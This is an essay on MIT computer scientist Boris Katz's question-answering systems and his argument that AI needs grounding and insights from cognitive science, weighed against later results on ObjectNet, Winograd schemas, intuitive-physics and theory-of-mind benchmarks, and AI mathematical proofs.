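# Boris Katz on Cognitive Science, Innate Structure and Human-Level AI

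## Katz's question-answering systems and his early doubts about machine intelligence

Boris Katz is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who has spent more than four decades getting computers to answer questions in ordinary English. He built START, an early question-answering system, and IBM took several ideas from it for Watson, the computer that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Yet Katz doubts that such machines understand language. He argues that training machines on ever more text will not produce real understanding, and that AI must build on developmental psychology, cognitive science and neuroscience. He made that case most fully in a 2019 interview, but his doubts go back much further, and some of the sharpest are about systems he contributed to.

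Katz first encountered computers in the 1960s as a student at Moscow University, which had a BESM-4, a mainframe that accepted only octal code. One of his early programs wrote poetry. He told Knight (2019), in *The man who helped invent virtual assistants thinks they’re doomed*, that the poems "appeared to be produced by an intelligent entity" and that he decided on the spot to spend his life working on intelligent machines. His later complaint about AI is largely that people mistake the appearance of intelligence for real intelligence.

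Katz left the Soviet Union for the United States in 1978 and began developing the question-answering system START in the early 1980s, as Hardesty reported in *The Brains Behind Watson* (2011). In 1989, reporters in the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's press room asked it questions about the Voyager 2 spacecraft's encounter with Neptune, according to *Boris Katz*, a biographical page from MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. START went on the web in December 1993, and Katz (1997) wrote in *From Sentence Processing to Information Access on the World Wide Web* that it had answered millions of questions.

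The biographical page also lists him as a co-leader of the Visual Intelligence Thrust at the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, which MIT and Harvard run together. The page has no date, so he may no longer hold the post. In a 2015 lecture, Katz said the group aimed to combine techniques from computer vision, language processing, cognitive science and neuroscience, and to learn how the brain carries out the same tasks.

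### How START answers a question

The name stands for SynTactic Analysis using Reversible Transformations. In the 2015 lecture Katz took as one example a sentence describing a picture: "The person who picked up the yellow lemon placed it in the bowl." (His full version adds that the bowl was on a table.) START first parses the sentence, which means that it works out the grammar: who is the subject of "placed", what "it" refers to, which noun "yellow" describes. Linguists draw the result as a tree. Trees are awkward to store and search, so START converts them into ternary expressions, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. In simplified form the lemon sentence becomes:

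| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| person | pick up | lemon |
| lemon | is | yellow |
| person | place | lemon |
| place | in | bowl |
| bowl | on | table |

The verb "place" appears as a subject because the bowl is where the placing happened. START also numbers the words. If the picture showed a tall person and a short one, the numbers would distinguish them. Numbering the verb links the bowl to this particular act of placing. START puts tense and articles in separate expressions.

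Triples of this kind can represent differently worded sentences in the same way. Idiart, Villavicencio and colleagues, including Katz, explain in *How the Brain Represents Language and Answers Questions* (2019) that "John ate the cake" and its passive counterpart both reduce to John, eat, cake. Triples also preserve distinctions that a keyword search loses. In *Gathering Knowledge for a Question Answering System from Heterogeneous Information Sources* (2001), Katz, Lin and Felshin described parsing an entire encyclopedia and asking what frogs eat. Matching on relations returned the three correct entries, while matching on the words "frog" and "eat" returned 33, including entries on the cobras and cranes that eat frogs. This is only one question, and it suits the method, but it shows how triples can filter out irrelevant entries.

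To demonstrate matching, Katz switched to a sentence from *Tom Sawyer* in which Tom greets his aunt, who is sitting by an open window. A user asks whether anyone was sitting by an open window. START turns the question into triples, looks for the same pattern among its stored triples, and matches "anyone" to the aunt. A generator then converts the stored triples back into English and replies that Tom's aunt was sitting there.

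The lemon sentence would go through the same steps. To answer "Did anyone put a fruit in a bowl?", START would need the information that "put" can mean "place" and that a lemon is a fruit. It could then reply that a person placed a lemon in the bowl. The fruit match works in only one direction, since a stored sentence about some fruit would not justify an answer about a lemon. The generator can also produce sentences that were not stored. In the lecture, Katz added a few relations to the lemon triples, and the generator produced a new question asking whether the person would pick the lemon up again soon.

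START can also answer questions using material it cannot read, such as pictures or long passages of prose. It relies on annotations, which are short English sentences or phrases people write to describe what a piece of information contains. For example, someone might attach "Polar bears live in the Arctic" to a paragraph about polar bears. START matches a user's question against the annotation and returns the paragraph. For tables of facts, it identifies an object and a property, such as France and population, and a companion program called Omnibase fetches the value from a website.

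### Rules that people wrote

The harder cases are sentences that mean the same thing and have different structures. "The patient surprised the doctor with his fast recovery" and "The patient's fast recovery surprised the doctor" yield different triples, and a question in one form would miss an answer in the other. START gets across the gap because someone has written a rule that equates the two. In the notation of Katz and colleagues, slightly adapted, with n for nouns and v for a verb:

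(n1, v, n2), (v, with, n3), (n3, related-to, n1) ↔ (n3, v, n2), (n3, related-to, n1)

Here n1 is the patient, n2 the doctor and n3 the recovery. The rule applies only when v is an emotional-reaction verb. This condition makes the approach workable, because about 300 English verbs, including "confuse", "anger" and "impress", allow the same rewording and can share one rule. The verb "load" does not allow it ("the crane's containers loaded the ship" is gibberish). Katz and Levin (1988) drew on linguists' research into the lexicon for such regularities in *Exploiting Lexical Regularities in Designing Natural Language Systems*. Katz has suggested that a program could collect the verb classes from a large body of text, as he presumes children do, but START's rules came from people.

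Katz and colleagues acknowledged in 2001 that extending START's knowledge was "a time-consuming task that requires trained individuals". They expected that a system like theirs would either stay within a narrow domain or require a great deal of labour until someone found an easier way to produce the rules. They proposed recruiting ordinary web users to write annotations, but doubted that people with little linguistic background could write the rules.

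Unlike START, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it, adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, as it processes an enormous quantity of writing. Nobody gives it a rule for "surprise". If both wordings occur often enough in similar surroundings, the model may come to treat them alike, but what it has learned is spread over its parameters, where a linguist can't simply read it. START improves when a person writes another rule or annotation, while a language model improves by scaling, which means adding data, computing power and parameters. The learned system can cover far more this way, but its answers are harder to trace, which mattered to Katz. One can trace a START answer to the triples that matched, whereas with learning systems, Katz complained in 2015, you may get good results and "have no idea why".

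START, like a language model trained only on text, connects the word "lemon" to other words but not to anything yellow or sour. Both lack what researchers call grounding, the connection of words to what people see, touch or do in the world. Katz's group studies grounding, and MIT CSAIL's *Infolab*, an undated profile of the group, lists how language "is grounded in visual perception" among the group's interests.

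Innate structure, the other term that recurs in arguments about Katz, is the knowledge or machinery that a learner has before any experience. In a machine, it is whatever the designers build in, so START is nearly all innate structure. This does not imply a theory of infancy, since an engineer can write rules by hand simply because they work, without supposing that babies are born with them.

### Siri, Watson and the Toronto error

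Katz's doubts also applied to two commercial successors of his work. Between 2005 and 2007 his group built StartMobile, which let people type requests into an ordinary mobile phone, such as "remind my mother to take her medicine at 3:00 p.m." *A Natural Language Interface for Mobile Devices* (Katz, Borchardt and colleagues, 2018) calls it an important precursor to Apple's assistant Siri, and the MIT biography calls the group's technology a major inspiration for Siri. Neither source is independent of Katz. Katz said in 2015 that Nokia funded the work but passed it up because the company wanted START to run on the phone itself, and he could not persuade it that a distant server would do.

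START's influence on Watson was more specific. In 2003 the US National Security Agency started a research program on question answering that brought Katz together with a group from IBM. Katz told Hardesty that halfway through the program, researchers had already developed nearly all the techniques Watson would use. He said IBM took ternary expressions, annotations, the object-and-property scheme and the method of splitting a hard question into easier ones from START. For example, one *Jeopardy!* clue asked which of the four countries without US diplomatic relations lies farthest north. Watson could first find the four countries and then compare their latitudes to get the answer, North Korea.

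These methods worked when a clue had a tidy grammar and a structured source held the answer. For the many clues that met neither condition, Watson relied on statistical machine learning. IBM loaded encyclopedias, newspapers and databases into its own machines because the quiz's producers had ruled out the web. For each clue, Watson retrieved tens of thousands of loosely matching documents, drew candidate answers from them, scored and ranked the candidates, and produced a confidence estimate. This took two hours on one processor and three seconds on several thousand processor cores. Katz, whose ideas IBM had borrowed for Watson, told Hardesty that the weighing of thousands of candidates was the most important part of the design.

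The same weighing produced the mistake that Katz has cited ever since. In the category "U.S. Cities", Watson had to name the city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. The answer is Chicago, with O'Hare and Midway, but Watson answered Toronto. Katz explained in the 2015 lecture that Watson had learned from past clues that the category is often a weak guide, so it gave "U.S. Cities" little weight. It had also found that Toronto has a team in the American baseball league and that one of the city's airports is named for a war hero, though from the First World War.

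The error is more informative about Watson's method than about its accuracy, since Watson won the match easily. A person who hears "U.S. Cities" rules out Toronto at once, whatever circumstantial evidence favors it, but Watson treated the category as one more piece of evidence to weigh with the rest.

### What Katz said between 2001 and 2015

Katz was cautious about machine intelligence well before Watson. In a 2001 paper, Katz, Lin and Felshin wrote that computers "will not soon be able to fully process and understand language", and listed common sense and inference among the unsolved problems. In April 2011, two months after the quiz, Katz called Watson "a great achievement" but "not yet the holy grail". Hardesty reports that he thought Watson's blunders showed it was incapable of anything like human cognition.

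Katz spoke to the American broadcaster NPR about Siri and Watson, apparently later that year, since Siri was described as new. In its summary of the conversation, MIT CSAIL wrote that systems that think like humans were "still years away". The wording may not be Katz's own, and it is too vague to count as a forecast.

Katz gave a reason for this doubt in the 2015 lecture. He advised his audience to take claims that machines now beat people at some visual tasks "with a grain of salt", because people have always built tools that outdo them. A five-dollar calculator multiplies better than anyone in the room, he said, and for a hundred dollars one can build a gadget that plays better chess. On this view, a program that tells 20 breeds of dog apart better than a person does has not solved vision.

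He then tried to show what machines lacked. A colleague had asked people to write down questions about hundreds of images. One question, about a picture of a sporting contest, was "Who is winning, yellow or red?" To answer it, a viewer has to know that such contests have winners and losers, that "yellow" and "red" stand for people in those colours, that spectators in red do not count, and that the contestant on the floor is probably losing. Katz also played a video so blurred that it had almost no detail. His audience still saw a man talking on the phone and then turning to his computer. The sharp version showed that they were wrong, and Katz said it would be extraordinary if machines could make mistakes like that one. People fill the gaps with their knowledge of what usually happens in the world, and machines lacked this knowledge. His partial remedy in 2015 was to supply it in English through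 a system like START.

The calculator comparison is a good reply to anyone who infers general understanding from one superhuman skill. But it offers no way to recognise understanding in a machine that did have it, and it weakens as a single system takes on more tasks. Katz told the students that he did not have a dramatically better solution.

Katz closed with Watson. He praised it as engineering but said that its success had not brought us "even an inch closer to understanding human intelligence". His criticism is about science, since a machine can win a quiz without helping us understand how people answer questions. As he put it, IBM wanted to know whether a computer could compete with the best human players, and Watson's win showed that it could. His criticism applies to those who took the victory for a discovery about the mind.

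The lecture and the 2019 interview make up most of what Katz has said in public about machine intelligence. He seems never to have given a date or a probability for human-level AI, meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. No statement by him on catastrophic risk from AI has come to light, and no interview about chatbots after 2019. The dblp bibliography *Boris Katz* lists papers up to December 2025, several of them on language models or on recordings from inside the human brain. But he wrote these with many co-authors, and one can't tell from a paper on keeping secrets safe in a language model whether he thinks the model understands the information it holds.

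## Katz's case against learning language from text alone

Katz's interview with Knight appeared in *MIT Technology Review* on 13 March 2019. They discussed Siri, Amazon's Alexa and GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had just announced. Katz said he felt proud of the assistants but almost embarrassed by them, because people think they are intelligent when "it's not even close".

### The argument of the 2019 interview

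Katz begins by acknowledging that statistical methods are good at finding regularities. Language has plenty of them because people keep saying the same things. The predictive text on a phone uses counting to suggest the next word, often before the user has thought of it. A system that captures such regularities can act as if it were intelligent, and Katz calls this "the fictitious nature of much of the current progress".

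This argument is strongest as a point about evidence. A machine may produce a sensible sentence because it understood something or because people have written many similar sentences before, and we can't tell which from the sentence alone. Fluency is weaker evidence of understanding when people are more predictable.

Katz applied this to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on eight million web pages. He found its output "very impressive indeed" but was not sure what we learned from it. So much training, he said, had ensured "local coherence (syntactic and even semantic)". He accepted that neighbouring sentences were grammatical and made sense together, but not that this amounted to understanding.

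Katz said he had never seen parents put "an encyclopedia in the crib" and tell the baby to learn from it, yet researchers were training computers that way. In his account, babies first touch things, then see objects and events, and eventually hear people talk about them. Newborns in fact hear speech from the first day, but his argument requires only that the senses overlap. Hearing "lemon" while holding one helps a child work out what the word refers to, and each sense supplies information the other lacks. The link also works in reverse, since people who hear a description imagine the scene. He wondered whether researchers had made the problem harder by studying language, vision and touch separately.

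From this he concluded that AI should build on developmental psychology, cognitive science and neuroscience, and that its models should reflect what is known about human learning. MIT CSAIL's profile of his group includes his statement of this conclusion. Katz called the proposal "one way forward", but added that real progress would come only when AI researchers started talking to people in other fields.

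He also complained that all the ideas behind machine learning were 20 to 25 years old and that engineers had merely made them work. This adds little to the case, because an old idea may just have needed faster computers, and we can't infer its limits from its age.

### Three claims in one argument

In the interview, Katz combines claims about how children learn, what understanding is, and which kind of engineering will succeed, but one can accept any of them and reject the others.

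Katz's claim about children is his safest. Nobody learns a first language from an encyclopedia, and he is surely right that a human brain could not learn one by reading millions of unexplained sentences. But a computer can process far more text than a person can. GPT-2 was trained on eight million web pages, which would take a person about fifteen years to read at a page a minute, day and night.

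Katz never defines understanding. At times he seems to mean a set of abilities, as when he asks whether a robot could tell what "it" refers to in a remark about a book and a box. In that sense, a machine trained only on text might understand, and testing would show whether it does. At other times he seems to mean grounding. In that sense, a text-only machine can't understand however well it performs, but an engineer couldn't use this to predict what the machine will fail to do.

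The engineering claim follows from the one about children only with a further premise. One possible premise is that a machine must learn language the way people do. The cheap calculator from Katz's 2015 lecture counts against this, since it multiplies better than anyone without having learned arithmetic as people do. The other is that text leaves out something essential that no amount of it can replace. That may be true, but people write down a great deal of what they see and touch, so a program trained on text gets much of this information second-hand. How much is an empirical question, and Katz offered no measurements in the interview.

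A weaker conclusion does follow. Children learn language from far fewer words than GPT-2 did, so anyone who wants machines to learn efficiently has good reason to study how children learn. Katz's group had already started such research.

### A parser that learned from captioned videos

A little over four months before the interview, the group presented a program that learned the meanings of sentences by watching videos. Ross, Barbu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding language acquisition by training semantic parsers using captioned videos*, described it as learning in a setting closer to a child's. Katz was one of the five authors and supervised Ross's master's thesis on the same parser, *Grounded semantic parsing using captioned videos* (2018). He told MIT News, for *Machines that learn language more like kids do*, that a child gets "redundant, complementary information from different modalities",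 which is nearly the same argument he later gave Knight.

The program is a semantic parser, which turns a sentence into a formal expression of its meaning. For "The woman is picking up an apple" the right expression is:

λxy. woman x, pick_up x y, apple y

This means that x is a woman, y is an apple, and x is picking up y. Researchers usually train such parsers on sentences that people have paired with the correct expressions. Ross and colleagues gave theirs only the caption and the video. The parser proposed many possible meanings for the caption, and a vision program called the Sentence Tracker estimated how likely each one was to be true of the video.

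To do this, the Sentence Tracker first runs detectors that draw boxes around possible people and objects in every frame. The researchers set the detectors to accept even doubtful boxes, because the program can discard a false apple later but can't easily recover a missed one. It then links boxes from frame to frame into tracks, one for each participant in the candidate meaning. Each condition, such as "pick_up", has a small statistical model of its own, a hidden Markov model, which describes the stages an event goes through and how the boxes should behave in each. The program searches for the tracks and stages that fit best overall. Leaving out the weights, it maximises

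Σ (f + g) + Σ (h + a)

The first sum runs over participants and frames. In it, f is the confidence that a box contains the object, and g measures how plausibly the box has moved since the last frame. The second sum runs over conditions and frames, where h measures how well the tracks fit the current stage of an event and a measures how plausibly one stage follows another. Because the program evaluates both sums together, a candidate meaning that includes an apple can direct the search to a faint apple that the detector had nearly missed.

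Whether a candidate is true of a video is a weak training signal, though. "There is an object" is true of every video, and dropping a condition from a candidate never makes it less likely to be true. A parser could therefore do well by treating most words as meaningless, or by inventing a new meaning for a word whenever a new video required one. Ross and colleagues added two features to discourage this. These act as an inductive bias, which makes a learner favour some conclusions over others that fit its data equally well. The captions also constrain one another, because an entry for "cup" has to work in many videos.

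The parser learned a lexicon, which lists the grammatical roles and meanings each word can have, and a set of weights for choosing between possible readings. After training, it could parse new sentences without video.

MIT News wrote that the parser watches captioned videos "with no other information", which is misleading. The researchers supplied:

- general rules for combining words into phrases
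- 98 starting entries for the lexicon, which were generic patterns of grammar and meaning
- a stock of predicates such as "pick_up" and "near" from which to build meanings
- two ready-made detectors, one for people and one for other objects

They also needed models of what each predicate looks like on video, since training adjusted only the lexicon and the weights. In the original Sentence Tracker, people had coded these models by hand, according to *Discriminative Training* (2013). So the parser already had a model of what picking something up looks like, and had to learn that English speakers call it "picking up".

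The 401 videos showed people performing 15 actions with 20 kinds of object in 10 colours. The researchers balanced the combinations so that the action could not be guessed from the object. Crowdworkers wrote the captions, and the team removed those that went beyond what the vision program could detect, such as remarks that someone was lazy. This left 1,200 captions containing 169 different words. The team used 720 captions for training, 120 for tuning and 360 for testing.

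Ross and colleagues scored the parser with F1, which combines the share of its answers that were correct with the share of all correct answers that it found. An exact match had to agree completely with the human annotators' expression, and a near miss could differ from it in one predicate.

| How the parser was trained | Exact match | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct expressions for every sentence | 0.846 | 0.939 |
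| Videos, with the full vision program | 0.201 | 0.591 |
| Videos, checking only which objects are present | 0.046 | 0.367 |
| Correct expressions assigned to the wrong sentences | 0.136 | 0.349 |
| Captions assigned to the wrong videos | 0.000 | 0.104 |

The parser learned from the videos. Shuffling them destroyed its performance, and removing everything but the objects eliminated most of its exact matches, so actions and spatial relations mattered. But its exact score of 0.20 is low, and not far above the 0.14 of a parser trained on correct expressions attached to the wrong sentences. That baseline is demanding, though, because such a parser can still exploit patterns in the expressions.

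The near-miss score is higher but overstates the parser's accuracy. For "She places the toy car down on the table", the parser replaced "put_down" with "in" and got everything else right, which counts as a near miss even though the action is lost. The exact score is too strict because it accepts only the annotators' expression, even when another expression means the same thing. Some of the errors came from vision. Carrying a shirt and wearing one are hard to distinguish by following boxes, and "hold" is true of almost every scene in which someone handles an object.

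Andrei Barbu, a co-author, told MIT News that with vision "you don't need nearly as much data". The experiment doesn't establish that, because it had no text-only learner for comparison. It compared learning from videos with learning from annotated sentences, which worked much better. The case for videos is that captions cost less than expert annotations.

A later paper, *Learning Language from Vision* (Ross, Mao and colleagues, 2019), did compare the trained system with a language model, BERT. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Sentences that mean the same should be true of the same videos, so the system generated imaginary videos from one sentence and checked the other against them. It scored 73.8%, effectively a tie with BERT's 73.2%, although BERT had trained on tens of thousands of examples of the task and the video system on none. This is the most favourable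 result for Katz's approach in this line of work, but it was preliminary and came from a collection of sentences about visible scenes that the group was still assembling.

The parser supports the claim that seeing can help a machine learn what sentences mean. It is weaker evidence about how children learn, because they also touch things and get answers from adults. It also did not establish how far a system trained on text could go.

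### ObjectNet and the charge of inflated progress

Katz had told Knight that some of the progress in AI was "inflated". Nine months later his group published *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019), which offered a way to measure how inflated it was in vision, though not in language. Most image collections come from photographs that people chose to share, which show chairs upright and plates in kitchens. A program can exploit those patterns just as predictive text exploits patterns in speech. *ObjectNet* tried to remove these patterns from the images.

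They paid crowdworkers to photograph household objects at home. A phone app randomly assigned each worker one of four rooms, one of 50 rotations for the object and one of three camera angles. To avoid influencing the choice of object, the app showed an animated box instead of a sample picture. Nearly 6,000 workers sent in 95,824 images, and the team kept 50,000, covering 313 kinds of object. About a quarter of the submissions were photographs of screens, from people who didn't have the object. In other respects the pictures were easy, with the object near the centre and little in front of it. There was no training set, and the rules forbade training on the images.

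The group tested six well-known systems dating from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, the standard image collection. The test used the 113 kinds of object that appear in both collections. Accuracy fell by 40 to 45 percentage points. MIT News, in *This object-recognition dataset stumped the world's best computer vision models*, reported a fall from a high of 97% to between 50% and 55%. Those figures appear to allow each system five guesses. ResNet-152, a widely used system, got 29% with one guess. People got about 95% in a preliminary test with seven annotators.

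The random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints explain much of the fall in accuracy. Between the best and worst settings, accuracy differed by about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint, and using only the favourable settings restored most of the lost performance. Retraining on ObjectNet did not help much. When the researchers broke their own rule against it and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight images per object, accuracy rose 10 points, from 29% to 39%, compared with a gain of about 37 points typically seen on other datasets. With 64 images per object, accuracy reached only 50%.

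Katz told MIT News, "People feed these detectors huge amounts of data, but there are diminishing returns." He added that no one can view an object from every angle and in every context. He told Axios, for *An obstacle course to make AI better* (2019), that a robot should recognise a chair that is upside down. His co-author Dan Gutfreund of IBM went further, saying that notions such as rotation "are not built into the architecture" of the detectors. Gutfreund's claim is closer than Katz's to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's case for innate structure.

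Part of the original drop came from the group's test, which asked the systems to name one object in a picture that often contained several. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, found that showing them the object cut out from its surroundings recovered up to about 30 points, which still left a gap of at least 15.

Later systems closed most of the rest. The highest published scores appear to be those in *Perception Encoder* (2025), a paper from Meta about a model of the same name:

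| Model | 113 shared kinds | All 313 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder, largest version | 88.2% | 79.0% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version tested | 88.0% | 78.1% |
| InternVL-C | 80.6% | 67.2% |

Researchers usually report only the 113 shared kinds, which favours models that do well on ImageNet, so the second column is fairer. The scores date from April 2025. By September 2026 Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 still had the best averages in the comparison of image models from *IronViT* (2026), but that comparison did not include ObjectNet.

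Perception Encoder learned from 5.4 billion captioned pictures, nearly 400 times the number of images in ImageNet. The changes that improved its ObjectNet score were general. Random cropping, brightness changes and mirror-flipping during training added 2.4 points, and further training on captioned videos added about one more. None of this gives a model a built-in notion of a three-dimensional object. Katz may still be right that returns diminish, since the improvement took so much more data, but they had not diminished nearly as far as the 2019 results suggested.

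Katz could fairly reply to anyone who credits text alone that these models learn from pictures and words together, as he recommended. But *DINOv3* (2025) describes a model that learned its visual features from images without captions. On ObjectNet, that model scored slightly below Perception Encoder and above SigLIP 2, so combining words with vision seems to be optional, at least for this task.

ObjectNet therefore supports Katz's word "inflated" for the vision systems of 2019, whose ImageNet scores greatly overstated how well they would recognise an object in an unusual place, such as a kettle in a bathroom. The progress was real, however, because systems that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet. In December 2023, MIT News reported in *Image recognition accuracy* that researchers' use of ObjectNet had since improved their models. Katz used the stronger word "fictitious" about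 language, which ObjectNet does not test.

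## Whether later AI systems answer Katz's case

Katz did give Knight an example that tests language. Suppose a robot is helping you pack, he said, and you tell it that a book won't fit in the red box "because it is too small". The robot should understand that the box is too small. If you say "too big" instead, it should understand that the book is too big. The two sentences have the same grammar, so a listener has to know something about books and boxes to tell what "it" refers to.

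Katz said that this often takes a deep understanding of the world, which was "currently beyond the reach of our machines". He said this understanding includes common sense, intuitive physics, an understanding of other people's beliefs and intentions, and the ability to visualise and reason about cause and effect. He also wanted machines that could act in the physical world. A machine that did all this in 2026 would count against his further claim that machine learning "will not solve the problem of real understanding", but not against his claim about what was "currently" out of reach, which covered only the machines of 2019.

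### The book and the red box

Katz's sentence closely resembles one that the computer scientist Hector Levesque published in 2011: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small." Replacing "small" with "large" makes "it" refer to the trophy instead of the suitcase. Researchers call such a pair of sentences a Winograd schema, after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. Levesque proposed these pairs as a test of how well a program understands language.

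The pairing makes it hard to score well by guessing. Testers pick one sentence of each pair at random and ask what the pronoun refers to. A program that always chose the nearer noun would be right about only one version of each pair, so it would score about 50%. Levesque also ruled out pairs that word association could settle. For example, a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast is too easy, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

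*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how quickly programs went from chance-level to near-human scores. At a competition in 2016, the best of six programs got 58% on 60 new pronoun problems, little better than chance. On the original sentences, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), no system beat chance until 2018, when one scored 57.1%. Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5% in May 2019, two months after Katz's interview, and another group reached 90.1% that November.

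The programs that did this were language models with further training on the same kind of problem. They had no robot body and did not go through a childlike stage of development. On this example, Katz's critics are right that prediction at scale produced, in eight months, what he thought needed a new approach.

Kocijan and colleagues, who include Gary Marcus, deny that this solved common sense. They cite experiments by Elazar and others, who attributed the high scores partly to lax scoring, clues left in the sentences and knowledge the models picked up from the training text. When they corrected for these, the scores dropped significantly. But the experiments focused on models trained specifically for the task, and Kocijan and colleagues concede that the experiments don't cover later models that succeeded without such training.

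They also conclude that it was a mistake to assume a machine needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. This conclusion defends Katz, but his pronoun example no longer supports his case. He used it to show that machines needed a deep understanding of the world. If the models of late 2019 resolved the pronoun without understanding, the task did not require any, and if they did understand, he was wrong about what text can teach.

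### Physics in pictures

Intuitive physics has been much harder for machines, at least when tested on video. Babies tend to look longer at events that surprise them, so psychologists can test what babies expect by showing them impossible events. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method for machines. Its 1,416 videos, made with a video-game engine, test whether a viewer knows that objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and don't pass through each other.

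The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in the way. The ball can roll straight on only if the path is clear, so, as with Winograd's pairs, a program can't succeed by reacting to one feature of the scene. The researchers asked models that handle language whether each video was plausible. For models that predict video, they measured the prediction error and treated it as surprise. As *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains, this assumes that a model whose predictions capture real physics will make smaller errors on possible events than on impossible ones.

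People scored 96.4%. The best model, Meta's video predictor V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5%, and the best model that handles language, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.6%. Guessing gives 50%. The human figure is a majority vote of three people, which raises it slightly, but Bordes and colleagues also reported each model's best run. An earlier version of V-JEPA had scored 98.3% on an older test with simpler scenes. That success did not carry over to realistic scenes and moving cameras. Similarly, the vision systems of 2019 did badly on ObjectNet.

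These were the models of mid-2025, however. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of AI agents in science, recommends that any finding that agents cannot do something be retested whenever a new model appears. In October 2026, Guo, Gu and colleagues published a broader test of 25 models, many of them much newer, in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*. It has 522 questions about photographs and silent video clips, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars or why someone stopped running after a bus. Models and people answered in their own words, and an answer counted as correct only if it met every criterion the question writers had set.

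| Type of question | People | GPT-6 Astra (best model) |
|---|---|---|
| Time and causes | 97.0% | 58.2% |
| Physics and space | 94.9% | 53.6% |
| Social understanding | 89.1% | 46.1% |
| Patterns and context | 89.2% | 55.6% |
| All questions | 93.1% | 53.6% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6% without the pictures, so it could not answer most of the questions from text knowledge alone. Most failures came from misreading what was visible or missing what the scene implied, and only 5% came from faulty reasoning about the scene. On questions about whether an action was feasible, 62% of the failures were errors about size or fit. Language models have resolved Katz's sentence about the box since 2019, but in 2026 they often can't tell from a picture whether something will fit.

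The human score may be too high, because the researchers kept only 522 of the 3,466 questions that people wrote and required every reviewer to agree on the answer, which favours questions that people find easy. The models are also improving quickly. GPT-6 Sol scored 31.2%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 46.6%. When Guo and colleagues let models use software tools to inspect the pictures again, Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 41.2% to 57.7% on a subset of 388 questions, and GPT-6 Astra reached 59.3%. But the tools barely reduced errors about depth, because zooming in on a flat picture doesn't reveal how far away things are.

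Models do better on written physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade models' answers and found that the leading benchmarks were nearly saturated. A model can therefore do well at academic physics and still be bad at judging a parking space. *Pixels to Principles* (2025) offers a possible reason. When asked to describe a simple video of a rolling ball, models often invented some details and left out others, which suggests that their vision and language were poorly connected. This result fits Katz's suspicion in 2019 that studying the senses separately had made the problem harder.

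### Beliefs, causes and action

Psychologists use a simple story to test whether children understand that other people can hold false beliefs. Someone puts an object in one place and leaves, and somebody else moves it. A child who understands will say that the first person will look in the old place. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review attempts to test machines this way. GPT-4 matched people on many published stories, but it had probably seen them in training. On 40 newly written stories, it did about as well as six-year-olds.

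Tomer Ullman tested the older GPT-3.5 on a variation of a standard story in which someone finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and believes the label. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, the model often got the person's belief wrong. Katz would expect this sort of error from a model that has only read about transparent bags and never looked through one. But according to Keller and Eisenmann, other researchers later removed many such errors by adding a little text that spelled out what transparency implies.

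Newer models can influence beliefs as well as answer questions about them. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to give characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects around a simulated building. For instance, to make Olivia believe that a clock is still in the cupboard, a model might send her out of the room before moving the clock. Some tasks involved beliefs about what another person believed. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. Its success rate varied more than theirs when the researchers changed the setting, such as from a hospital to a wedding. The 40 human participants used a visual click-and-drag interface, so the comparison isn't exact.

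The systems' strongest results on social understanding thus come from situations described in words. With pictures, GPT-6 Astra scores 43 points below people. However, Guo and colleagues caution that their questions about mental states measure agreement with the annotators, who might misread a stranger's face.

There is a similar gap on questions about causes. In his 2015 lecture, Katz said that people can look at an image and tell what past events led to it and what might happen next. The October 2026 test includes both kinds of question. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 56% of the questions about past events, 53% of those about the future and 61% of those about physical causes. Across all the models, nearly half of the failures on physical causes came from missing a decisive detail in the picture, so these scores don't measure causal reasoning alone. They also don't measure the ability to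 test a hypothesis by intervening in the world, which *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) describes as part of human understanding.

None of these tests requires a machine to move a real object. Katz's robot would have to find the book, judge the gap, lift the book and try again if it jammed. The picture questions test only the judging. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 56% of the questions about feasible actions. On the questions about what is within reach, it got 22% and Claude Opus 5.5 got 59%. Judging size poorly would hinder a robot, but the robot could also push the book and feel whether it goes in, and tests on photographs don't measure how much that would help.

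### Proofs and forecasts

Katz gave no date for human-level AI, so nobody can judge his accuracy as a forecaster. In 2015 he told students that real visual and language understanding were extraordinarily hard problems and that "we need to be patient". Since then, machines have produced results in mathematics that few would have expected from a technology that, in his words, captures regularities.

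In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder (May 2026) reported in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning..." that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026) reported in "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" that an internal model found the counterexample and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

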